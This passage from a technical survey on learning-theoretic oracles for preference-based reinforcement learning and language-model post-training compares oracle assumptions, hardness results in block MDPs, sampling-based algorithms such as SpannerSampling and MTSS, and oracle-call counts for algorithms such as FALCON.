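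Dann and colleagues also use the tabular case to rule out OLIVE, an optimistic algorithm that needs few samples in a wide range of environments. In each round, OLIVE searches for the value function and policy with the highest predicted return that satisfy constraints from earlier data. Dann and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard even when the environment is a small table and the learner knows every expectation exactly. All three oracles on their list run in polynomial time on such tables. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to them, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any other oracle that runs in polynomial time in the tabular case. Optimistic preference learning raises a similar concern, because choosing the most optimistic policy can mean maximizing a convex function even in a tabular environment.

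### Seven oracles compared

Three further questions make these tests easier to apply to preference learning. Each reflects a difficulty that arose in the previous sections, but none comes from the literature.

- Does the objective split into a sum over data points? If it does, engineers can train on small random batches and need to change only the loss function.
- Is the problem convex when rewards are linear? If it is, an optimizer can find the best solution and check how close it has come. Tabular rewards are a special case, with one feature per entry.
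- Does the algorithm's guarantee tolerate approximate answers? No training run returns an exact optimum.

The next table applies the tests to the oracles behind the five approaches. The entries for plain regression and the worst-case value of a policy come from Jiang and Xie's assessments. The other entries are inferred from the algorithms' objectives and proofs.

| Oracle | Practical counterpart | Splits over data points? | Convex for linear rewards? | Effect of an approximate answer |
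|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fit (greedy sampling) | Training a reward model | Yes | Yes | Adds to the statistical error |
| Reweighted fit (RegCB) | Training on weighted examples | Yes | Yes | Shifts the confidence bound slightly if the class is convex |
| Posterior sample (PbTS) | An ensemble of reward models | The log-posterior does, but the learner needs a sample, not a maximum | Yes, so sampling is efficient | Adds loss in proportion to the distance from the true posterior |
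| Optimistic fit (MEX, VPO, XPO) | DPO with a small bonus | For comparisons, only with calibration | No | Little harm near the global optimum, no guarantee at a local one |
| Pessimistic fit (VPO) | DPO with an imitation loss | Only with calibration | Yes | Little harm near the optimum |
| Worst-case value for a policy (PSPI, APPO) | Alternating gradient steps | Yes for APPO, not in general for PSPI | Yes | Adds the same amount to the loss |
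| Policy optimization (greedy sampling) | PPO | No, because the policy generates its own data | Concave in the policy's probabilities | Can cost far more than the error itself |

The plain fit does best on every test, provided it is an offline fit. SquareCB needs an online regression oracle, which is a stronger assumption. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that predicting a fully adversarial sequence remains hard even with an offline oracle. Prediction is easier if no example is much more likely than under a fixed base distribution. KL-regularized policies satisfy such a condition when the prompts come from one distribution, although the likelihood ratio can be as large as exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1.

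The weights in the reweighted fit pose little difficulty, because a construction cited in Zhu's dissertation turns any online regression oracle into a weighted one. The artificial labels are more demanding. RegCB fits an example with the label 2 when rewards cannot exceed 1, so no function in the class could have produced the data. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, distinguish an optimization oracle, which must find the best fit to any dataset, from a learning oracle, which must succeed only on independent examples that some function in the class explains. Learning can be much easier than optimization. For linear threshold functions, which indicate on which side of a plane a point lies, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples that such a function explains, but cryptographic evidence suggests that the problem is hard with arbitrary labels. The binary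 search therefore needs an optimization oracle, even though many of the guarantees for plain fits need only a learning oracle.

An earlier section showed that an optimistic fit fails the convexity test, but its guarantee can still tolerate small errors. If each fit in MEX falls short of the best possible objective by s, the proof still holds with Λ + s in place of Λ, where Λ is the term that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. However, there is no general bound on the shortfall at a local optimum.

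Computing PSPI's worst-case value may be impractical with neural networks. Jiang and Xie describe the min-max problem involved as hard to tune, despite some reported successes. The deep-learning implementation of PSPI avoids this problem by fitting value functions backward in time, as ordinary methods do. But it has already fixed the value functions for later steps when it fits the first, so pessimism about the total value has little effect on them and the guarantee no longer holds. This difficulty comes from the Bellman equation. In a contextual bandit, finding an unfavorable reward function is a plain minimization, so the oracle is easier to justify for text than for robots.

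Errors in policy optimization matter more than one might expect. Suppose a policy falls short of the best KL-regularized value under the fitted reward by e. Its KL divergence from the exact solution is then e/β. With rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits its additional loss under the true reward to

e + √( 2e/β ).

At β = 0.1, an optimization error of 0.001 could therefore cause a loss of up to 0.14, because the error can shift the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. The guarantee for greedy sampling omits this loss because it assumes the exact closed-form policy.

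### When a regression oracle is too weak

An oracle can pass all these tests and still not be enough for the task. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves this for regression in block MDPs, which model environments with complicated observations but simple underlying dynamics.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, every observation x comes from one of a small number of latent states, which the learner never sees. A decoding function φ⋆ maps each observation to its latent state, and the next latent state depends only on the current one and the action. The learner has a class Φ of candidate decoders that contains φ⋆.

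For example, a robot with a camera moves around a building with a few rooms. Its observations are photos and the latent states are rooms. Each photo has enough detail to identify the room, but the robot isn't told which photos show the same room. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the numbers of rooms, actions and steps and in log|Φ|, however many photos are possible. The computation is harder, because without an oracle the known general methods take time polynomial in |Φ|, which grows exponentially with network size when Φ is a class of neural networks.

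The natural oracle is one-context regression. It takes photos labeled 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 depends only on the room, and returns a predictor of that probability for new photos. A label might record whether the robot found a charger soon afterward. Golowich and colleagues compare this problem with reward-free exploration, where the goal is to find a set of policies that together reach every latent state about as often as possible.

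A simplified version of their construction shows why exploration can be harder. The latent state is a random bit b. The learner sees an observation and chooses a bit a, and the next state is the sum of a and b modulo 2. A learner that could read b would choose a = b and always reach state 0. Each observation contains

- a random string of bits;
- the parity of those bits of the string that a secret key selects, with b added and the result flipped with probability 1/2 − δ;
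- an encrypted copy of b, so that anyone with the key can decode the observation.

In regression, each observation comes with a label that agrees with b, say, 75% of the time. Adding the label to the noisy parity cancels b and leaves a clue about the key. If δ = 0.01, this clue is correct with probability 0.505. Exploration has no labels, so the natural way to cancel b is to combine the two observations from one episode. Both are noisy, so the resulting clue is correct with probability only 0.5002. Distinguishing a coin with this bias from a fair one takes on the order of 25 million flips, compared with 40,000 for the clue from regression.

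Recovering the key from such clues is called learning parities with noise. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time this takes grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ, a variant of a standard assumption in cryptography. They show that, for any constant power, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than regression by at least that power of H · |A| · |S| · log|Φ|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of latent states. The full construction needs many steps because, in the two-step version, random actions already reach both states often.

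This result compares the difficulty of two problems, but Golowich and colleagues also show directly that a regression oracle may not help, even when the goal is to maximize a reward. To use the oracle, the learner has to supply labels that carry information about the latent state. For example, it could label photos 1 after a left turn and 0 after a right turn, which works if the two turns lead to different mixtures of rooms. In the environments they construct, however, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture at any given step. The two-step example has this property too, since the second state is 0 half the time whichever bit the learner chooses in advance. An efficient learner that cannot decode the observations therefore cannot pose a useful regression problem. If sufficiently strong pseudorandom permutations exist, any algorithm needs either exponential time or an oracle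 with exponentially small error.

### Minimal oracles

Rohatgi and Foster look for a minimal oracle, meaning one that is sufficient and necessary for a task. If an oracle is necessary, any efficient solution to the task provides an efficient implementation of the oracle, so assuming the oracle requires nothing beyond what solving the task efficiently already requires. For reward-free exploration in block MDPs, they show that two-context regression is minimal under a mild condition on Φ. This oracle receives pairs of observations, each pair with a label whose probability depends on the two observations' latent states, and predicts that probability for new pairs.

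With pairs, the robot can create its own labels. To study left turns, it labels a pair of photos 1 if they show the views before and after a left turn. It labels a pair 0 if the second photo comes from a separate episode in which the robot moved at random. Suppose a left turn in the hall leads to the kitchen 90% of the time, and 30% of the substituted photos show the kitchen. The best prediction for a photo of the hall followed by one of the kitchen is then

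0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

The robot can use these predictions to infer how the rooms connect, even though they don't identify the rooms. It treats two photos as showing the same room if they receive nearly the same predictions when paired with each of many earlier photos. It then defines a reward for reaching each group of photos and trains a policy for each reward. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm repeats this for each step of the episode in turn and returns at most H²|S|² policies.

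The proof of necessity turns a two-context regression problem into an environment. An exploration algorithm sees x₁ and chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its action. The environment then shows x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², where y is the label, and otherwise moves to a dead end. A policy that reaches a particular latent state as often as possible must therefore predict the labels of the pairs that end in that state. The exploration algorithm returns one such policy for each latent state, and one-context regression determines which policy to use for a given x₂. The condition on Φ is that two extra states, including the dead end, are always recognizable.

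A weaker oracle, one-context regression, is enough if the learner can reset the environment to any observation it has already seen. The robot saves some photos, returns to the situation in one of them at random, takes a random action and records the next photo. It labels the new photo 1 if that photo came from, say, saved photo 7 and a left turn, and 0 otherwise. The saved photos are fixed, so the robot can predict the label from the new photo alone, which requires only one-context regression. This result and the hardness result of Golowich and colleagues are together strong evidence that resets make exploration computationally easier. Rohatgi and Foster call the oracle nearly minimal because they prove only that its noiseless version is necessary in this setting.

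These conclusions depend on the block structure. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of a transition is the inner product of a feature vector for the current state and action and another for the next state. PR-LSVI relies on similar structure but is given the features of the state and action, whereas here the learner has to find them. Rohatgi and Foster construct low-rank environments based on linear threshold functions in which exploration is hard even with resets, although one-context regression takes only polynomial time. Their proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which is true if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

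### What carries over to language models

Text generation avoids most of these difficulties. The learner sees the whole prompt and every token so far, and it knows which state each new token leads to. It can reach any state by writing the corresponding text, and it can return to a partial response and continue it differently. Knowing the state matters as much as determinism does. In the example with the random bit, the first state and the action also determine the second state, but the learner cannot see the first state.

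Golowich and colleagues show that learning in a single-step block MDP is computationally equivalent to one-context regression. This setting is a contextual bandit, so their hardness results do not rule out algorithms such as SquareCB or greedy sampling that treat a whole response as one action. They also give reductions to regression for block MDPs with deterministic dynamics and for offline learning when the data cover every policy.

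The equivalence is less helpful for text than it may seem, because it relies on trying actions uniformly at random and the computation is polynomial in the number of actions, which is enormous when each action is a whole response. If each action is a token instead, the number of latent states may be just as large, unless many partial responses are interchangeable. Assuming a regression oracle takes care of fitting the reward model, but finding a good response is still hard when good responses are rare.

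The hardness results are more relevant when something other than the learner determines part of the trajectory. In a long conversation, for example, a person's replies may depend on goals that the learner has to infer, and nobody can reset the person to an earlier moment. Resetting is easier in software environments if engineers can save the environment's state. Replacing rewards with human comparisons does not remove the hardness, because a learner that sees noise-free rewards could generate such comparisons itself.

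### Worst-case hardness and practical success

The main defense of strong oracles is that worst-case hardness has been a poor guide to machine learning. Cost-sensitive classification is NP-hard in general, but Dann and colleagues include it on their list because it reduces to binary classification, which has many practical algorithms. According to Rohatgi and Foster, much of the field's progress rests on the basic working assumption that gradient descent finds good minimizers. Someone who accepts this assumption for reward models could extend it to the optimistic fits in MEX or the unfavorable value functions in APPO, since both algorithms performed well in some experiments.

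Golowich and colleagues also start from the practical success of supervised learning, but they make a different argument. If supervised learning usually works, a proof that reinforcement learning is at least as hard as supervised learning does little to help practitioners predict where they will run into trouble. It is more informative to grant the learner a regression oracle and ask what remains hard. The oracle must not be too strong, though, because assuming one as hard to implement as the original problem gives no insight into how to solve it. A powerful enough oracle would also make deterministic block MDPs and block MDPs with no useful regression query look equally easy, while without any oracle they would look equally hard.

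Success in optimizing one objective is also limited evidence that another can be optimized. Golowich and colleagues point out that min-max problems raise theoretical and practical difficulties that minimization does not, and that even in minimization, the performance of gradient descent can depend on subtle features of the objective. Engineers have trained many reward models on the ordinary preference loss but have much less experience with optimistic fits, except those with tiny bonuses.

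*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures how demanding an oracle is by how many supervised-learning calls it requires and how accurate those calls must be. One of the oracles it considers is constrained planning, which receives a reward function and the set of all environment models whose training loss is below a threshold. This set is a confidence set, so the same measure can be applied to the kind of search that the five approaches are meant to avoid.

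Strong oracles are also harder to check. Engineers can test a plain fit by measuring how well it predicts held-out comparisons. The same test can show that an optimistic fit predicts well, but not whether the optimizer missed another reward function that fits the data equally well and gives a higher value.

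## What sampling from a language model can and cannot replace

For text, a policy-optimization oracle has to find the good responses among perhaps 10^470 candidates, and a analysis that assumes such an oracle leaves out the work of that search. A language model directly provides only a random response to a prompt. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much of the search a learner can do with such samples. They find that samples can replace the oracle, but that this takes more computation when the base model rarely produces the responses that the best policy favors.

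### Counting labels and samples separately

The learner receives prompts, chooses responses and asks for their rewards, which lie between 0 and R. It aims for a policy whose KL-regularized value is within ε of the best. Foster and colleagues count the reward labels, T_data, separately from the calls to a sampling oracle, T_comp, because a label may require an expert or a formal proof checker, while a sample requires only computation.

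They study linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) / β ),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features. If the reward is linear in these features, the best regularized policy belongs to this class. The weak sampling oracle takes a prompt and returns a response from π_ref, together with its features. The strong oracle does the same for any π_θ the learner names. The learner does not know the features in advance and sees them only for responses that an oracle returns, so it cannot scan all responses for promising features.

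Any language model can implement the weak oracle. The strong oracle is less realistic for text, because a policy that reweights whole responses usually has no simple token-by-token form. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds even for learners with the strong oracle, while their algorithms need only the weak one.

The coverage measure C is the largest value of π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. As in the analysis of greedy sampling, the KL penalty keeps this ratio at or below exp(R/β).

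### Rejection sampling in place of policy optimization

If the learner already has a reward function f, it can sample from the best regularized policy for f without any training.

1. Draw many responses from the base model and average exp(f/β) over them, which gives an estimate Ẑ of the normalizing constant.
2. Draw further responses one at a time, and accept each response y with probability exp(f(x, y)/β) / (Ẑ · M).
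3. Return the first response accepted.

M must be at least four times the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's. The output then follows the exact closed-form policy except with probability δ, and the procedure uses at most 8M · ln(4/δ) + 1 samples. Reducing δ by a factor of ten adds only about 18 · M samples. This is an advantage over approximating a policy-optimization oracle with a training run, where a small error can cause a much larger loss.

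The two-response example from the discussion of greedy sampling shows how many samples this method can take. An ordinary response has reward 0, an excellent one has reward 1, the base model gives the excellent one with probability 0.001, and β = 0.1. The best policy gives the excellent response about 96% of the time, so C is about 957. With M = 4C and δ = 0.01, generating a single response takes at most about 183,000 samples. About half of these are used to estimate Ẑ, and the rest are reserved for step 2, which needs only about 3,800 on average. A trained policy would need one sample per response, but it would have to be trained first.

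### A hidden response

No learner in this framework can avoid a requirement of this kind. Foster and colleagues prove it using a single prompt with Y possible responses. The base model gives a hidden response with small probability p, a useless response the rest of the time, and never any of the others. The hidden response has reward 1, and its features are a random unit vector θ⋆ in d dimensions. Every other response has reward 0 and only zeros as features.

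The learner can look for the hidden response in three ways. It can sample from the base model, which succeeds with probability p per call. It can guess a response and ask for its reward, which succeeds with probability 1/(Y − 1). With the strong oracle, it can also try to steer the model toward the hidden response by choosing θ, which multiplies the odds of that response by exp( θ · θ⋆ / β ).

Steering helps only if θ points in roughly the same direction as θ⋆, and in high dimensions a random guess almost never does. For example, suppose β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and p = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A random unit vector typically has an inner product of about 0.011 with θ⋆, which multiplies the odds of the hidden response by only 1.25. The hidden response becomes as likely as the useless one when the inner product reaches 0.5, but fewer than one in 10^400 random directions have an inner product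 that large.

The theorem allows any coverage bound C⋆ and sets p to the larger of 1/C⋆ and exp(−1/(2β)). For R = 1, a learner that comes within 1/4 of the best value with probability 3/4 must either ask for at least Y/8 reward labels or make a number of sampling calls of order

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C⋆ }.

When d is at least 1/β³, the first term is no smaller than the second, which leaves the minimum of exp(1/(2β)) and the coverage. Labeling an eighth of all responses is infeasible for text.

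The difficulty here is purely computational. A learner with access to the features of all responses could identify the only one with non-zero features and would need a single label to confirm its reward. XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels however poor the coverage is, whereas online DPO without a bonus can need about min{C, exp(R/β)} labels. At best, therefore, poor coverage increases the number of samples a learner needs but not the number of labels.

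The lower bound assumes oracles that return a response's features but not its probability. In the construction above, the exact probability of the useless response under π_θ determines θ · θ⋆, so d well-chosen values of θ would be enough to compute θ⋆ and steer sampling to the hidden response. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities may carry more information than features, and they leave lower bounds for that case open. This gap matters only for the strong oracle, because probabilities under the base model alone contain no information about θ⋆.

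### SpannerSampling

SpannerSampling makes this trade of samples for labels using the weak oracle. In the first of its two phases, it collects a spanner, a small set of response pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter.

1. Draw a prompt and many pairs of responses from the base model.
2. For each pair, compute the feature difference v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) and its width √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ), where Σ is the same kind of matrix as in PR-LSVI, built from the pairs collected so far.
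3. If the width exceeds a threshold ν, ask for both rewards, store the pair and update Σ. Otherwise, discard the pair without asking for labels.

Each stored pair shrinks the width in its own direction, so the set stops growing after about d/ν² pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The learner can keep sampling to look for rare but informative responses, and it needs labels only when it finds one.

In the two-response example, suppose the excellent response has one non-zero feature, equal to 1, the identity enters Σ with weight 1, and ν = 0.2. A pair is informative only if it contains one response of each kind, which happens about once in 500 pairs. After n such pairs the width is 1/√(1 + n), so the learner stops after storing 24 pairs. It draws about 24,000 responses but needs only 48 labels. A learner that labeled every response it sampled would need about 24,000 labels to collect the same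 evidence.

The second phase repeats four steps.

1. Fit θ by least squares to all the labels so far.
2. Draw a prompt and a comparison response y₂ from the base model.
3. Draw y₁ by rejection sampling from the best regularized policy for a truncated reward. This equals θ · ( φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) ) if the pair's width is at most ν, and zero otherwise.
4. Ask for both rewards and add them to the data.

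The learner returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Truncation limits the number of samples that rejection sampling needs. Without it, an error in θ could give a high score to a response that the base model almost never produces, and rejection sampling might then need far more draws than C would suggest. The algorithm sets ν so that the fitted reward difference is wrong by at most about β for every pair that passes the width test. Such an error changes exp(reward/β) by at most a factor of e. The learner's policy then produces any given response no more than about 2e² · C times as often as the base model does, for most prompts and comparison responses. The algorithm therefore sets M = 8e² · C, or about 59 times C, so it needs a bound on C in advance.

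Truncation treats a response with an uncertain reward as no better than a typical one, so it isn't a form of optimism. The learner can do this because the first phase has already labeled the uncertain responses that the best policy is likely to produce. The widths used for truncation also take little computation, because linear features give them a closed form and the learner computes them only for responses it has sampled.

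Up to logarithmic factors, Foster and colleagues prove that SpannerSampling needs

T_data ≈ R² d² / ( β · min{ε, β} ) labels and T_comp ≈ C · (R²/β²) · T_data² samples.

The number of labels does not depend on coverage, and for ε below β it grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in XPO's bound. As in greedy sampling, the faster rate comes from the quadratic loss under a KL penalty. Truncation avoids the exponential factor that appears in the bound for greedy sampling, because the reward's squared error can then be measured under the policy that the learner samples from.

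| Method, for linear softmax policies | Reward labels | Responses sampled | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can reach min{C, exp(R/β)} | As many as labels | Convex fit each round |
| XPO | About d²/ε² | As many as labels, not counting the fit | Non-convex fit each round |
| SpannerSampling | About R²d²/(β · min{ε, β}) | About C · (R²/β²) · T_data² | Polynomial in C, d, 1/β and 1/ε |

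For d = 10, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 10,000 labels and 10^10 · C samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With C = 957, the sample bound is about 10^13 complete responses. The real requirement may be far smaller, as the first phase of the two-response example suggests, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible. The finished policy also needs a number of samples proportional to C for every response it gives.

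The guarantee is for numerical rewards. For comparisons, Foster and colleagues replace least squares with a likelihood fit, which increases the number of labels by a factor exponential in R. The lower bound carries over to comparisons in full because rewards in the hidden-response construction have no noise. The hardness results for block MDPs carry over for the same reason.

### Why a different training loss is not enough

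SpannerSampling changes how the learner selects and generates responses, while XPO and VPO change the training loss and then sample from the resulting policy. Foster and colleagues call exploration proper if every response the learner gets feedback on is sampled directly from some π_θ in the class, whatever form the final policy takes. SpannerSampling is improper in both phases. Even discarding uninformative pairs makes exploration improper, because the remaining responses no longer follow the base model's distribution.

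The theorem concerns proper learners that are data-efficient, meaning that the number of labels they need is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the probability of failure. For R = 1, no such learner can run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ, even with the strong oracle and a single prompt. Since the coverage C is at most exp(1/β), this also rules out running times polynomial in C. SpannerSampling stays within both the label and time limits, so the obstacle is the restriction to proper exploration.

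The theorem assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables. Under the hypothesis, no randomized algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(n)) whether n such conditions can all be satisfied at once. The proof needs this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, because 1/β grows as (log d)³ in the hard problems, so exp(1/β) exceeds every polynomial in d.

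The proof encodes a logic puzzle called Max-k-DNF in the features. The puzzle has d variables and m clauses, each of which specifies values for up to k variables, such as "1 is true, 4 is false and 7 is true". The goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes a response, with feature 1/k for a variable that must be true, −1/k for one that must be false and 0 for the rest. With probability exp(−1/β), the base model returns one of these responses, chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it returns a useless response whose features are all zero. The true parameter θ⋆ encodes a best solution to the puzzle, with 1 for each true variable and −1 for each false one.

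The policy π_θ multiplies the weight of a clause by exp(1/β) if θ satisfies it fully, which cancels the base model's low probability. If even one variable is wrong, the multiplier is much smaller. Suppose k = 3, β = 0.05, and θ assigns 1 or −1 to every variable. The policy returns a clause about 9% of the time if θ satisfies 10% of the clauses, but less than once in 600,000 draws if θ satisfies none. A proper learner therefore sees an informative response only after it has found a θ that already solves much of the puzzle.

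To turn such a learner into a puzzle solver, Foster and colleagues run it and report a reward of 0 for every response. These rewards are correct as long as the learner draws only the useless response. If one of its policies has a noticeable chance of drawing a clause, the signs of that policy's θ satisfy a good share of the clauses. If none does, the simulated rewards are probably all correct, so the learner must return a good policy, which also gives a good solution. The argument requires data efficiency because a learner with exp(1/β) labels could wait for clauses to appear by chance.

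The number of possible responses does not make the problem hard. An intermediate version of the theorem, for learners that also return a policy in the class, holds even if their running time is polynomial in the number of responses. A learner that could list every response could choose the one that scores best under a noisy reward function, as PR-LSVI does, and learn from few labels. But a policy that always chooses one response is outside the class, because it is not a linear softmax policy with the given β and bounded θ.

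The theorem implies that no optimizer can carry out XPO's fits efficiently on every problem with linear softmax policies. Changing the bonus cannot help as long as the learner samples from the fitted softmax policy. The theorem also applies to greedy sampling, for which Wu and colleagues left open whether the exponential factor is necessary. With linear rewards and the strong oracle, greedy sampling is proper and each round takes polynomial time, so under the same hypothesis the number of labels it needs cannot be polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε.

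These conclusions are about worst-case problems that encode a logic puzzle, so we can't use them to predict how XPO performs on ordinary prompts. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether exploration could be made efficient by a loss that leads to a different kind of policy, for example by using a different regularizer, such as χPO's.

### Exploring token by token

Coverage of whole responses can be extremely poor. Suppose a response consists of 20 steps, the base model takes the right step half the time, and the best policy almost always does. The best policy is then about twice as likely as the base model to get each step right, but about a million times as likely to get all 20 right. A learner that could score each step would need to draw about 40 single steps if it used rejection sampling at every step, but about a million whole responses if it sampled those instead.

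Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage, C_tok, as the largest ratio of the best policy's next-token probability to the base model's, over all prompts and partial responses. It is 2 in this example. Their multi-turn algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of samples polynomial in C_tok instead of C. It works backward from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of partial responses that determine the parameters there, much as SpannerSampling collects pairs, and then fits a softmax policy for the next token. The numbers of labels and samples don't depend on the vocabulary size, so a step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

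MTSS requires the best policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which is a stronger condition than a linear reward. A token's value depends on its possible continuations through β times the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so it need not be linear in the features even when the reward is. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because its polynomial bounds are much larger than SpannerSampling's.

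Some form of the condition is necessary, because being able to sample tokens after any prefix is not enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves lower bounds exponential in the response length for samplers with this access. Such bounds hold even when the sampler can also use an approximate reward model that scores partial responses. If a partial response gives no reliable sign of whether it leads to a good full response, working token by token has no advantage.

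When the base model does contain such signs, the learner needs to be able to return to a partial response. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, shows why with a hidden path of H tokens. The base model slightly favors the correct next token at each step on the path and chooses uniformly off it. A learner that must start every response from the beginning sees the model's preference at step 100 only if it has taken the previous 99 steps correctly. If there are two possible tokens and the correct one has a probability of 75%, this learner needs at least 780 billion samples to tell apart two paths that differ only in the 100th and last token. A learner that can keep a partial response and sample the next token repeatedly can recover the whole path, with 95% confidence, from 6,100 single-token samples.

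Log-probabilities do not remove this barrier. Rege proves that a learner that can only start from the beginning gains nothing from seeing even the full next-token distribution at every visited point until a sample reaches the informative part of the path. The same gap appears in KL-regularized training. In a family of problems with one rewarded response, a learner that can return to prefixes finds the exact best policy with one reward label and about H · log H token samples. A learner that cannot return to prefixes needs exponentially many samples in H, given any fixed number of labels. People who train their own model can always continue from a chosen prefix, so this restriction mainly affects people who use a model through an interface that doesn't allow it.

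Neither MTSS nor SpannerSampling comes with experiments, but *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tests a related idea. It computes a width from the model's internal representations and adds it as a bonus to the score of each possible next token, so that successive attempts at a problem differ more. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, the method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when the number of attempts was small, but more once it exceeded roughly 512 to 640, depending on the size of the bonus. This is consistent with the theory, in which a learner explores by drawing additional samples. However, the guarantees for linear softmax policies assume fixed features, and a transformer's representations change during training. Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but are less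 sure how to handle transformers.

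## How many oracle calls are needed and what each one costs

An oracle-efficient algorithm can still be impractical, because a polynomial number of calls can be far too many to make. *Bypassing the Monster*, by Simchi-Levi and Xu, cites an early contextual-bandit algorithm with optimal regret that makes on the order of T⁶ calls to a cost-sensitive classifier over T rounds, or about 10³⁶ calls for a million rounds. A later algorithm, also oracle-efficient, makes on the order of √(KT / log|F|) calls, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, K = 10 responses and log|F| = 10.

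### Counts for a million rounds

The next table gives the number of oracle calls for the main algorithms described so far and for FALCON, the algorithm from *Bypassing the Monster* that combines inverse-gap weighting with an offline oracle. The last column gives the formulas' values with all constants set to 1 and, unless otherwise noted, a million rounds.

| Algorithm | Kind of call | Number of calls | Example |
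|---|---|---|---|
| χPO or pessimistic VPO on fixed data | Fit over policies | 1 | 1 |
| Online VPO, XPO, greedy sampling | Plain or modified fit | T | 1,000,000 |
| SquareCB, MinMaxDB | Update of an online regression oracle | T | 1,000,000 |
| RegCB | Weighted regression | T^(3/2) | 1,000,000,000 |
| P2R | Weighted fits in two binary searches | Two searches per pair of trajectories | About 34 fits for each pair |
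| FALCON, T unknown | Offline regression | log T | About 20 |
| FALCON, T known | Offline regression | log log T | 4 |
| APPO | Unfavorable value fit and policy update | R²H² log\|A\| / ε² | About 14,000 for R = 1, H = 10, four actions and ε = 0.1 |

RegCB's number of oracle calls is consistent with running a search for every prompt, where each search takes 1/α refits at a precision of α = 1/√T. For a convex class, the faster binary search needs at most 17 refits per bound at a precision of 0.01, but a prompt with ten responses can still need up to 170.

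A call to an online oracle takes much less computation than a call to an offline one, because the online oracle only processes one new example. Foster and Rakhlin show that SquareCB adds no overhead to the oracle's running time or memory. A million online updates can therefore take less computation than a few full fits, provided a suitable online oracle exists. Saha and Krishnamurthy point to efficient online oracles for linear classes. But Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) write in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* that it is unclear how to construct one for deep neural networks.

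Most online preference algorithms run an offline-style fit in every round. The version of VPO in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refits on all the data so far after each new comparison. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) also assumes one new comparison per iteration when it proves regret of order √T for linear rewards. At that rate, a million comparisons require a million fits, and the later fits each use hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

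The number of rounds APPO needs doesn't depend on the amount of data, but it grows quickly with the length of the task. For text with 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives about 11 million rounds at ε = 0.1. Much of this comes from starting with a uniform policy. log|A| is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the target policy to the starting policy, so a learner that starts from a good language model can use the actual divergence instead. In the two-response example from the previous section, the best policy is at most 957 times as likely as the base model to give any response, so the divergence is at most log 957, or 6.9. If we treat each response as a single action, the formula gives about 690 rounds.

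### How rare refitting works

FALCON divides the rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it fits a reward model to the data from the previous epoch, and it uses this model without changes until the epoch ends. Qin and Zhang keep this structure in their general framework, OE2D. If the learner doesn't know T, epoch m ends at round 2^m, so each epoch is as long as all the earlier ones together. If it knows T, epoch m ends at round

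2 · T^(1 − 2^(−m)).

For a million rounds, the epochs then end at rounds 2,000, 63,245, 355,655, 843,393 and 1,000,000. The learner explores without a model in the first epoch, so it fits a model four times.

These epoch lengths limit the loss from using an outdated model. Suppose a model fitted to n rounds of data loses about 1/√n per round. Epoch m ends at round τ_m and uses a model fitted to τ_{m−1} rounds, so its total loss is at most about τ_m / √τ_{m−1}. Substituting the formula for the epoch lengths gives √2 · √T for every epoch after the first, because the powers of T that depend on m cancel. The first epoch loses at most 2√T. With about log log T epochs, the total loss is of order √T · log log T, which is close to the best possible rate.

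We can use the same assumption to see how much each additional fit helps. Except in the last two rows, the next table uses the best epoch lengths for a given number of epochs in a million rounds. For simplicity, we assume the learner can reuse all earlier data, cap the loss per round at 1, and ignore the number of responses and the size of the reward class.

| Schedule | Fits | Approximate total loss |
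|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | 1 | 18,800 |
| Three epochs | 2 | 6,700 |
| Four epochs | 3 | 4,400 |
| Five epochs | 4 | 3,600 |
| Doubling epochs | 19 | 2,400 |
| Refit after every round | About 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

The second fit removes more than half of the loss, while going from 19 fits to a million removes only a sixth.

Rare refitting also makes an offline oracle sufficient, because the learner chooses every response in an epoch by the same rule. The examples in an epoch are therefore independent if the prompts are. If the learner refitted after every round, each example would influence how it chose later responses, so the examples would not be independent.

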